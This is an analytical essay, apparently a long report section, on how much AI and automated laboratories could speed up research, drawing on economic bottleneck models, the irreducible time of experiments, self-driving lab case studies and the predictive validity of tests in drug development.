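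The first row accounts for AI being only one kind of research machine. Research budgets also pay for buildings, materials, particle accelerators and other equipment that AI can't replace. This matters even more at the bottom of the table, where the ceiling of 225 assumes that every microscope and centrifuge also becomes infinitely good. If the half of machine spending that AI can't replace stays as it is, the same formula gives a ceiling of 18. A tenfold gain then requires AI to take over 78% of human tasks instead of 53%.

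Real machines will also have finite productivity. Jones assumes that people now do half of all research tasks. He calculates that if AI takes over 60% of those tasks, a tenfold gain requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's, and if it takes over 80%, about ten times is enough. Once AI can do most of the work, expanding the range of tasks it can do helps much more than making it smarter. If fewer than half of human tasks can move to machines, even the millions of geniuses in Amodei's datacenter can't bring a tenfold gain unless AI becomes able to take over more tasks.

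The smaller gains would still matter if they lasted. If productivity growth rose by 44%, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people would be about 50 times as well off after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the current rate. But the formula describes only the immediate gain, which would shrink over time if ideas kept getting harder to find.

### Money can't shorten a fixed wait

Jones measures progress per dollar, a measure more useful to a research funder than to a patient waiting for a particular drug. Money can ease some bottlenecks. A company with a larger trial budget can open more hospital sites and enroll patients sooner. But if the trial has to follow each patient for two years, doubling the budget doesn't shorten that period. The extra money could pay for a trial of a second drug, but that wouldn't bring the first one to patients sooner.

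For the development time of a single product, the relevant column is often the one for Amdahl's law, with *u* as a share of time instead of spending. The two shares can be very different. Leaving a batch of implants in warm salt water for a year to test whether the seals hold costs little more than the shelf space, but it adds a full year to the project if the next step depends on the result.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

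The results depend heavily on θ. With θ at −0.5, machines that were infinitely good at the tasks machines do today would multiply progress by 3.4 instead of 2.25, and a tenfold gain would require AI to take over only about 30% of human tasks. With θ at −2, such machines would multiply progress by 1.8, and a tenfold gain would require AI to take over 68% of human tasks.

Jones's main evidence for a θ of −1 is a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of fields of science and technology. They estimated how far a strong team member could make up for a weak one by looking at how teams' results varied with the people on them. They found a negative θ in every field, with a median of about −1.

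This is weak evidence about AI. A person on a team is not the same as a task, and the people in the study differed from each other far less than a scientist differs from a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast. The estimate also reflects how people organize research now. If thinking became abundant, laboratories would redesign their work to use more of it, for example by simulating a hundred designs before building one. That would make thinking a better substitute for experiments than the estimate implies, and θ less negative.

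The case that θ is negative, whatever its exact size, is much stronger. Jones points out that inverting a large matrix, a routine step in statistics, would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute. Economics has not advanced nearly as much. Similarly, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made one difficult step of biology fast and cheap but did not speed up drug design much. If θ were zero or higher, such enormous gains at one important task would have raised overall progress enormously.

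Not all economists build bottlenecks into their formulas this way. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) warn that experiments and clinical trials could hold back scientific output for a long time, but this warning fits Jones's model better than their own. Their model multiplies the productivity of four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, designing and testing), so a hundredfold improvement in generating ideas alone raises output a hundredfold, even if testing doesn't improve.

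### Measuring what AI can take over

The share of tasks AI can do should be easier to measure than θ. Jones suggests starting from tests like PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps that researchers can grade separately. In 2025, the best AI system completed 21% of the work. That figure is too old to describe current systems, but the same method could work in other fields. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable list of the steps in developing a drug or an implant, with the cost and duration of each.

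An AI that can do a task may still be too unreliable to take it over. Liang calculates that if an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a chain of 100 independent steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Someone therefore has to check the work, which adds a new human task. Liang expects this task to shrink fastest where a computer can do the checking, as with software tests and mathematical proofs.

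### Mathematics and drug development

Mathematics comes closest to having no bottleneck. A mathematician reads, looks for an idea, tries to turn it into a proof and checks the result, all of which is thinking. If AI can do 99% of the work in a project, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 100. An AI system can also fail thousands of times without losing much time, because it quickly finds out when an argument doesn't work. Jones's model predicts very large gains in such fields, which fits AI's recent solutions to famous open problems.

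In drug development, checking an idea takes laboratory experiments and trials in people. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) compared research to walking down a corridor of closed doors without knowing which are worth opening. AI can help identify which doors look promising. For example, GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists had previously known. But Jones said that choosing a door is often the beginning of the research process, since someone still has to make the material and find out whether it is useful.

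AI's achievements in mathematics are strong evidence that it can do very difficult thinking, but only weak evidence about how much sooner a drug will arrive, because original thinking takes up only part of development time. That limit is now a better reason for skepticism than the doubt, still reasonable in 2024, that AI would ever do original research.

Engineering falls between the two. Designing a chip is mostly thinking and simulation until the factory makes the first one, and engineers can simulate much of a new engine before building it. But certifying an aircraft still requires many physical tests.

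### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole US economy. (This is Charles Jones, not Benjamin Jones.) They call the slowest tasks "weak links" and measure the strength of bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how easily more of one thing can replace another. Since σ = 1 / (1 − θ), Benjamin Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, or a θ of about −2.3, which makes bottlenecks stronger.

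If AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well, output would rise by 18% with the paper's value of σ. With σ at 0.5, it would rise by 50%, which matches Amdahl's law because the calculation assumes that nobody moves workers or money to the remaining tasks. Infinite automation of 95% of tasks would raise output about 3.6-fold under the paper's formula. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%.

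History gives some support to the idea that tasks machines cannot do limit the gains from better machines. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, or at least 57% with the strongest bottlenecks they tried. As in Benjamin Jones's model, progress came mostly from giving machines more tasks. These estimates are rough, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated and when.

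In the forecasts, automation speeds up research, which then produces more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would otherwise be. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In practice, infinite income means that growth speeds up until the model no longer applies.

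Jones and Tonetti label these numbers preliminary, and the numbers have since changed. In Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the faster case is 13% in 2040. But in every version, growth takes decades to accelerate, because the last tasks that humans do slow everything else.

### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that the weak links will last. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. If machines take over the weak links, slow human labor is no longer the constraint, so σ no longer matters much. The blog bases the 2030 date on some demonstrations of robot dexterity and on AI's rapid progress on thinking tasks, which it expects to carry over to physical ones.

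Robots are easier to use in laboratories and factories than in homes or on streets, because owners can arrange the space to suit the machines. Even so, robots could take many years to spread. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which performed well in a US government desert race in 2005 but have taken more than 20 years to spread to ordinary roads. Today's AI learns new tasks much more readily than those cars did, so robots may well spread faster, but widespread use by 2030 would be very fast.

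Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines in general, and nobody can choose to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. Real companies have strong reasons to work on those tasks. A drug company limited by trials will use AI to design shorter trials before using it to find more molecules. Coey also objects that a model fitted to 40 or more years of data may not reflect what has changed in the last three to five. Both objections are good, but Coey doesn't model how much difference they make.

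Progress in AI can also shrink the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which each advance in AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. With θ at −1 and a fixed number of researchers, halving that share quadruples the ceiling on research output. Whether this can sustain growth depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for the whole economy, research effort must rise about ninefold with each doubling of technology to keep growth steady. If human tasks were the only constraint, their share would have to fall by two thirds with each doubling. If it fell faster, growth would accelerate.

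Feedback between fields makes bottlenecks easier to overcome. Better AI helps engineers design chips, and better chips let companies run more AI, so neither field has to rely on its own progress alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Tom Davidson and co-authors (2026) studied this kind of feedback and found that fast enough automation of research in two fields could in principle set off an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress, even if some tasks are hard to automate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also estimates that, if no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of AI research being fully automated. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

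AI research is unusually well suited to acceleration by AI, because an AI agent can change a program, run it and quickly see whether the change helped. Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labor, computing power and data as things that could weaken the feedback between better AI and faster AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the computing power that AI companies need for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage would stop the acceleration. In biology, testing a change may take a month of cell culture or several years of clinical trials.

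### What each side has to assume

In Benjamin Jones's model, the rate of progress rises less than tenfold only if at least about half of what researchers now do stays beyond the reach of AI and robots. If equipment stays as it is, a little over a fifth is enough. Anyone who expects a smaller gain must also assume that laboratories won't find ways to do without those tasks. It has become hard to argue that tasks that consist of thinking will stay out of reach. This is more plausible for physical work, but it depends on robots improving slowly.

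Anyone who expects rapid progress has to assume that machines will take over most human tasks reliably enough for people to stop checking them, and that better or more plentiful equipment will follow. Both seem achievable within a decade or two of research-level AI, since money and engineering can supply more robots and laboratories.

Estimating how much AI could shorten development also requires an assumption about waiting time, which automating tasks does not reduce. Suppose a project takes ten years, four of them spent waiting for an implant to age or for patients to respond. If AI and robots did all the work instantly, the project would still take four years, a speed-up factor of 2.5. To make it ten times as fast, developers would also have to cut the waiting to one year, by finding a quicker test that provides the same information or by persuading a regulator to accept earlier results.

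## How long an experiment takes, with and without automation

Much of the time an experiment takes is spent waiting. Cells have to divide and animals have to age, but samples also sit in the mail, in line for a shared machine, or in a freezer over the weekend. Better organization and robots can remove most of these delays in handling samples, but they can't make a mouse age faster. Automation therefore saves less time when more of the waiting is for processes that can't be sped up.

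### Irreducible time

The irreducible time of an experiment is how long it would still take if every person, machine, sample and permit were ready the moment the experiment needed them. Some typical values are:

| Process | Irreducible time |
|---|---|
| One division of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in rich broth | 20 minutes |
| One division of a fast-growing human cell line | about a day |
| Growth of a human tumor in a mouse until it is large enough to treat | commonly two to four weeks |
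| One generation of mice | about ten weeks |
| Dosing in a long-term toxicity study | six months in rodents, nine in other animals |
| Dosing in a study of cancer risk in rats | two years |

The lengths of the toxicity and cancer-risk studies follow international guidelines that American, European and Japanese regulators apply to drugs for long-term use. They depend partly on biology, because some damage takes many months to appear, and partly on policy, because regulators chose how long to look for it. These studies delay a project less than their length suggests, because a short first trial in people needs only a few weeks of animal dosing beforehand, and the two-year rat study can usually run alongside the human trials. After the dosing, examining the tissues and writing the report often take months more, but AI and robots could speed up most of that work.

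The irreducible time of an experiment depends on the method as well as the question. Growing a cell population a million-fold takes 20 divisions, which is about three weeks for human cells and seven hours for *E. coli*. A laboratory can shorten the wait by starting with a thousand times as many human cells from its freezer, which leaves only ten divisions, or by using bacteria if they can answer its question. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a materials laboratory that cut the time its samples spent in the furnace from between two and six hours to ten minutes. The longer time was a requirement of the old baking method rather than of the chemistry.

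Some waits are much harder to eliminate. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues write that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time". One of their examples is a crop bred to resist drought, which researchers have to grow for one or more seasons in different climates. Breeders can fit two seasons into a year by planting in both hemispheres, but they still have to wait for each crop to ripen.

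### Waits that only look fixed

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists delays that biologists face. Some are biological, such as the many months it takes to breed mice with the right genes. Many others are logistical or administrative. Samples wait for shipping and then for a sequencing machine, shared facilities have waiting lists, and lawyers at two universities negotiate the transfer of research materials. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months. Blekhman cites Amdahl's law and gives the example of a project in which reading and forming hypotheses take only 5% of the time, so speeding up those steps alone could shorten the project by at most 5%.

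Avoidable waits can take up most of a project. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the six to 12 months people would have needed. Its developers thought that better planning could have cut the time to two months, and that continuous operation could have cut it to one or two weeks. If they are right, more than 90% of the six months was avoidable.

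According to Blekhman, Capable, a San Francisco startup, announced a laboratory that goes from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To remove such waits, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the laboratory's six parts. A day is long enough to learn how quickly a mouse clears a drug from its blood, but not to learn whether the drug shrinks a tumor.

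Blekhman takes this as evidence that AI isn't what speeds up science. It is also evidence that laboratories can become much faster without any change in biology, once somebody has a reason to pay for the extra speed. A laboratory has little reason to keep a veterinarian on standby if it receives a few new designs a month, but much more reason if it receives hundreds a day.

### From 36 months to 3.6

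Hebenstreit and colleagues give the most explicit estimate of how fast biomedical research could become. It covers their framework's only physical task, carrying out the experiments, and eight cognitive ones: synthesizing existing knowledge, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, analyzing data, interpreting results, writing the paper and publishing it.

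They then searched five years of literature for measured speed-ups and found 20 figures in 16 publications. The figures fell into two clusters. One was below a factor of 3, and the other was above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive tasks. The table gives some of the larger speed-ups.

| Task | Usual time | With AI or robots | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300 |
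| Finding genes whose activity differs between samples | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes | 120–140 |
| Going from reading the literature to finished computational experiments | 7–14 weeks | 8 hours | 150–300 |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | 344 days | 8 days | about 40 |

Hebenstreit and colleagues chose a factor of 2 from the lower cluster for what current AI could do across all tasks. They chose 100 for thinking and 25 for physical work from the upper cluster, to represent the most advanced AI with robots. They call these choices conservative because some reported factors are higher. But the reported factors come from tasks that suited automation well, and researchers are more likely to publish a large speed-up than a small one. The baselines also differ. The 150-to-300-fold result compares eight hours of computing with calendar weeks, including nights and weekends. The factor is 35 to 70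 when measured against 40-hour working weeks.

Their formula separates the time that AI and robots can shorten from the time they can't:

*total time = (compressible time / speed-up factor) + irreducible time*

They apply it to a three-year project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months are irreducible. With the most advanced AI and robots, the project takes

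24 / 100 + 9 / 25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months,

which is ten times as fast. The three irreducible months grow from 8% of the project to 83% of it.

The three months are an assumption, and the answer depends mostly on them. Nine months would be just as reasonable for a project that includes one long-term toxicity study in dogs or monkeys. The total then becomes 24 / 100 + 3 / 25 + 9 = 9.4 months, and the speed-up factor falls from 10 to 3.8.

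| | 3 months irreducible | 9 months irreducible |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 months | 36 months |
| Current AI and robots (2 times as fast at everything) | 19.5 months (factor 1.8) | 22.5 months (1.6) |
| Advanced AI, people still do the physical work | 12.2 months (2.9) | 12.2 months (2.9) |
| Advanced AI and robots | 3.6 months (10) | 9.4 months (3.8) |

Adding robots to advanced AI saves more than eight months in the first column but less than three in the second. Making the AI even smarter would save almost no time in either column, because thinking already takes only a week.

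The formula also treats ethics approval and publication as thinking, although most of that time is spent waiting for other people. One study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite found that peer review takes 17 weeks, while each reviewer spends about six hours on a round. Another found that 199 days pass on average between a paper's first appearance online and its publication in a journal. If that delay of six and a half months stayed the same, the project with three irreducible months would take ten months instead of 3.6. The delay matters more to an academic than to a company, which can start the next experiment without waiting for a journal.

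### What eight researchers doubted

Hebenstreit and colleagues showed their estimates to eight biomedical researchers, each of whom had led a study published in a leading journal. Those studies had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary project, and the researchers attributed 73% of the time to cognitive tasks. That share is much higher than Blekhman's 5%, but Blekhman's figure covers only reading and hypotheses, while the 73% includes analyzing data and getting published, which the eight researchers named among their three slowest tasks.

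Most of the eight thought the factors of 100 and 25 were too high for the core of research. All seven who answered about designing experiments called the estimate too high. Seven of eight said the same about each of two other tasks, carrying out experiments and generating hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the factor of 100 plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight found it plausible for writing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

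Eight people are too few to establish what biologists think, and Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that their choice of experts may have biased the result. The reasons the eight gave are more informative than the counts. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a fixed amount of time, and another that the project had to measure an effect three months after an intervention. The formula doesn't apply the factor of 25 to waiting time, so these points don't count against that factor. They suggest that three irreducible months is too few for many projects.

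The doubts about hypotheses have held up less well. Although skeptical of AI's effect on science, Blekhman reports that two systems described in 2026 *Nature* papers, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, took hours to read the literature, refine hypotheses and interpret data, which usually takes a team weeks or months.

### How an automated laboratory works

An automated laboratory, or "self-driving lab", connects an AI planner to robots and measuring instruments in a closed loop. The planner proposes a batch of experiments. Software checks that the equipment can carry them out and translates them into instructions for each machine. Robots mix the samples and move them between instruments, which send measurements back to the planner. The planner uses these results to choose the next batch, which begins a new round.

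OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built such a loop around the AI model GPT-5 to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria, without living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds over six months, in which the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. Each plate held four copies of 78 recipes, plus controls. The best recipe made a test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published method's $698.

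The result is useful, but it doesn't show how much faster AI made the work, because nobody timed a human team on the same problem or gave one the same robots. The $698 figure comes from another laboratory's publication, not from a side-by-side test. Halfway through, Ginkgo's staff switched to a better DNA template and improved the bacterial extract, while GPT-5 gained internet access and a copy of the paper with the recipe it had to beat. Smith and colleagues credit these changes together for a jump in performance, so it's hard to tell how much came from the AI. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the previous record, still called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

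The timing is more informative than the price. Each reaction incubated for about 20 hours, so six rounds required only five days of irreducible time. According to Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty, the AI could analyze the results and propose new experiments in the time a person takes to fetch coffee and log in. Yet the average round took a month. Part of it went to sheer volume, since the first round alone filled 146 plates, and some reactions incubated for longer than planned when the laboratory was busy. People also had to buy chemicals that the AI asked for, prepare and load them, and fix solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately. With more machines and better preparation, the same six rounds might have taken a few weeks. (Scientific American gives the duration as two months, which would make the average round ten days and still leave most of it avoidable.)

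OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and automated laboratories as a way to remove that bottleneck. In the project it reports, the automated laboratory was the slowest part of each iteration.

### Throughput and duration

Descriptions of automated laboratories often say that they are so many times "faster" than people. Usually this refers to throughput, which is how many experiments a laboratory finishes per day, and not to the duration of one experiment. The two are related:

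*throughput = number of experiments in progress / duration of one experiment*

A laboratory can raise its throughput a hundredfold by running a hundred times as many experiments at once, without making any of them faster. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* That is about one every 0.3 seconds, but each experiment takes much longer than that because Recursion has to grow the cells, treat them and photograph them under a microscope.

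One of Hebenstreit and colleagues' largest physical speed-ups is based on 688 chemistry experiments, which a robot ran in 43 batches of 16. If it ran one batch at a time without a break, each batch took about four and a half hours. The researchers estimated that one experiment would take half a day by hand. The robot therefore finished the whole set about 40 times as fast, although a single experiment may have taken as long as before. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that such gains come mostly from parallel and continuous operation. Their formula nevertheless divides the duration of physical work by 25, which is justified only if the project consists of many experiments that can run in parallel.

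AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, provides a cleaner measurement. Its AI agents plan work with DNA and operate more than 20 instruments. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares running similar procedures one after another with merging them so the machines handle them together. Merging cut the total time from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7, a factor of 3.6. The baseline was the same laboratory with worse scheduling, so the whole gain came from using the instruments more fully. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports a factor of 3.2 from the version published in *Nature* in November 2026. In a separate test, AutoDNA worked without help from human experts and raised the yield of each step in making DNA from 93% to 98% over five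 rounds of changes, roughly matching what experts had already achieved.

Higher throughput can still bring a technology to market sooner. If a chemist has 1,000 molecules to test and can test ten a week, the job takes almost two years, while a robot that tests all 1,000 at once finishes in the time one test takes. A robot that could test 10,000 at once would take just as long, so the extra throughput would raise the field's rate of progress without finishing this job any sooner.

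### Choosing better experiments

The software that chooses experiments in an automated laboratory can also save time by reaching a result in fewer of them. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 comparisons from 42 studies, mostly in materials science and chemistry. To reach a given result, the alternative needed a median of six times as many experiments as the algorithm, with a range of 1.3 to 100 times.

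In most cases, the algorithm was compared with choosing experiments at random, which no competent scientist does. Comparisons with people are rarer and show smaller gains. In a simulated search for the best temperature at which to make a material, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. In a harder problem with ten variables, 50 chemists tried to improve the yield of a reaction. Their yields were 15% higher than the algorithm's over the first five experiments, but the algorithm was ahead by the fifteenth, and it eventually found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. These algorithms had no built-in knowledge of chemistry, so one that started with a chemist's knowledge should beat both them and the chemists.

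An algorithm that reduces the number of experiments doesn't always save time, because it needs the result of one experiment to choose the next. Suppose a random search needs 60 reactions of 20 hours each and an algorithm needs ten. The 60 random reactions can run at the same time on one plate and finish in 20 hours. The algorithm uses fewer chemicals, but running its ten reactions one at a time takes more than eight days. Automated laboratories usually compromise by running large batches over a few rounds, as OpenAI and Ginkgo did.

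### Fast mistakes

A quick result saves time only if it is right. The best-known dispute over the accuracy of automated results concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and identify the products with X-rays, and an AI uses each result to help choose the next recipe. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the X-ray data supported the claims, and the paper later received a correction. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher but doesn't give the baseline. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the lab stops and alerts a graduate student.

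The A-Lab could make samples faster than anyone could identify them. Any laboratory that automates production before verification can have this problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that such laboratories should be judged by the strength of their evidence instead of by a single speed-up factor. They would count attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. Counted this way, the A-Lab's 41 materials were attempts, and the number confirmed is disputed.

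More careful automation can catch some of its own errors. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes a Google prototype in which AI agents design molecules and test them with a liquid-handling robot. In one search, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but control samples showed that the molecule wasn't recognizing its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google's researchers still review the designs and supervise the robot. Some errors are harder to see, and *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) warns of contamination, mixed-up samples and instruments that drift without triggering an alarm.

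Mechanical reliability seems to be improving. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that AutoDNA performed 11,382 hardware operations in a single cycle of writing data into DNA and reading it back, and recovered the data exactly. If any uncorrected failure would have ruined the run, a machine would need fewer than about one such failure per 16,000 operations to have a better than even chance of finishing.

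### The cost of building them

Automated laboratories are expensive, although the price depends on what they do. A Ginkgo system that opened at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in December 2025 cost $47 million. The Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley spent $1 million on a setup that isolates microbes from cattle guts, and runs it with one automation engineer and one microbiologist. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that the fixed cost of setting up a workflow can cancel the benefit for a small or one-off project. That favors shared facilities, and Ginkgo now sells remote access to its robots by the experiment.

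Tomašev and colleagues expect that without major investment in laboratories, cheap ideas from AI will simply move the backlog to the laboratory bench.

Shorter rounds would shorten a drug project only modestly. The earlier time budget assumed 1.5 years of thinking and 16 rounds of three months each before human trials. Suppose automation cuts 12 of those rounds to two weeks each, while the other four, a year of animal safety studies, take as long as before. The rounds would then take about 1.5 years instead of four, and the whole project would take 11 years instead of 13.5. If AI also did all the thinking instantly, the project would take 9.5 years, a speed-up factor of 1.4.

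## How many experiments are needed, and what prediction can replace

A project can also finish sooner by needing fewer rounds of experiments. In the time budget for a drug, cutting the number of rounds from 16 to eight saved two years, more than doing all the thinking instantly. Researchers can skip a round only if they already know its result, or know enough that the result wouldn't change what they do next. AI can supply that knowledge only if existing data contain the answer in some form.

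### Thinking instead of testing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argue that experiments would hold such an AI back less than people expect. They accept that slow experiments limit the gain from faster thinking, as in Amdahl's law. But they think a good enough reasoner could also spend less time on experiments, because it could:

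- find the answer in old data
- find a faster test that is just as reliable
- replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run in parallel
- put several questions into one experiment and do the extra work of untangling the results
- build a tool that runs experiments faster
- prepare for every likely result and skip the test

Some of these remove a round, while others only shorten it. People already work this way when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers constantly try things that don't quite work, while the builders of space probes think very hard before launch and include as many experiments as they can.

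They also cite Einstein's general relativity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. They write that the theory wasn't tested on new data for eight years, and that careful thinkers didn't need the test. The wait was actually under four years, from November 1915 to an eclipse in May 1919. Eight years is the gap from 1911, when Einstein made an earlier prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the right value, and he corrected it by further thinking before anyone had measured the bending, which helps their case. But biologists have nothing comparable to the few equations that cover every star and planet.

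### The Human Genome Project

Their example from biology is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of a human's DNA. They write that people expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. By their account, researchers used improved methods to map most of the genome in the last two years.

The overall dates are right. The project began in 1990 and announced a finished sequence in April 2003, taking 13 years instead of the planned 15, a speed-up factor of 1.15. But the rush came earlier than they say. The project's scientists reported that coverage of the genome rose from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly 15 months, ending in mid-2000. They spent most of the remaining three years closing gaps and correcting errors, and about 8% of the genome was still missing until 2022. Competition also helped, since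 the company Celera had announced in 1998 that it would finish first.

The project is good evidence that people who work on a bottleneck can make one stage many times faster. Its first eight years went largely into maps and methods and produced only that first 10%. The project is weaker evidence about how many rounds of experiments are needed. Laboratories can cut DNA into pieces and read them all at the same time, so more and better machines finish the work sooner, but a drug project has to learn from one batch of molecules before it can design the next.

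Reading the genome also turned out to be much easier than understanding it. As Asimov Press notes, biologists often can't predict which genes to edit to make a cell do what they want, because a single protein can take part in dozens of processes and the way DNA folds matters.

### Facts that nobody has recorded

A reasoner can't find an answer in data that nobody has collected, and as Transformer, a publication about AI, notes, "That which has not been measured cannot become training data." Meteorologists can at least describe the atmosphere with equations, but biologists don't have a complete list of the body's parts, let alone the rules those parts follow.

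Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows. Asimov Press writes that nobody can reliably predict whether it will make a working protein from a plant gene that a biologist inserts. Most measuring methods show a cell at only one moment, and many kill it, so researchers can't watch what the same cell does next. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

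Some missing facts are too dull for anyone to have written down. A London laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was making one of its projects fail. A smarter scientist might have suspected the gasket sooner, but would still have had to check it.

Chaotic systems pose a different problem, since small errors grow even when the equations are known. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as accurately extends a useful forecast by less than a week. In medicine, chaos is a less serious obstacle to prediction than missing data. A drug developer only needs to predict whether patients usually get better, and averages like this can be predictable even when the path of each molecule isn't.

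Suppose engineers want a glucose sensor that can stay under the skin for five years, with a soft coating that nobody has ever implanted. An AI has read every existing paper, patent and safety record. What could it work out before the first animal study?

| Question | Can existing data answer it? |
|---|---|
| Will the electronics overheat the tissue? | Yes, from the power they use and the equations for heat flow |
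| Will the body react to the sensor? | Yes. Immune cells gather around almost any implant within days, and scar tissue usually follows within weeks |
| Are the coating's ingredients poisonous? | Mostly, if toxicologists have tested each of them |
| How thick will the scar be after two years? | Only roughly, from experience with similar materials |
| Will the coating crack after four years in a moving body? | Only roughly, from aging tests on related plastics |
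| How many people in 10,000 will have a serious reaction? | No. Nobody has ever worn one |

The AI could throw out every design that would fail for a known reason, which might save several rounds of animal studies. It couldn't skip the long study at the end, because the purpose of that study is to find problems nobody has thought of. Prediction from old data works best for products that resemble old products, so the engineers could make the sensor more predictable by choosing a coating that surgeons have used for decades, but then they would give up whatever the new coating was supposed to improve.

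### Why a slightly better test beats many more tests

When researchers can't deduce how a treatment will affect people, they test it on a substitute, such as a simulation, cells in a dish or a mouse. The substitute's predictive validity is how well its results predict the results in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) measures this as a correlation. For mice, the correlation is 1 if the candidates that do best in mice always do best in people, and 0 if results in mice don't help predict results in people.

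Their model gives each candidate a score on the test and a score in people. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation measures how closely they are related. A company picks the candidates whose test scores exceed one threshold, and a pick succeeds if its score in people exceeds another. The table shows the share of picks that succeed for a disease where 1% of candidates would work, if the company picks only the top-scoring 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

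| Correlation with results in people | Picks that succeed, best 1 in 1,000 | Picks that succeed, best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much here as testing ten times as many candidates. With a correlation of 0.1, testing ten times as many candidates achieves almost nothing, because it mostly finds ones that are unusually good at passing the test. Scannell and Bosley find that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can help more than a tenfold, and sometimes even a hundredfold, increase in testing.

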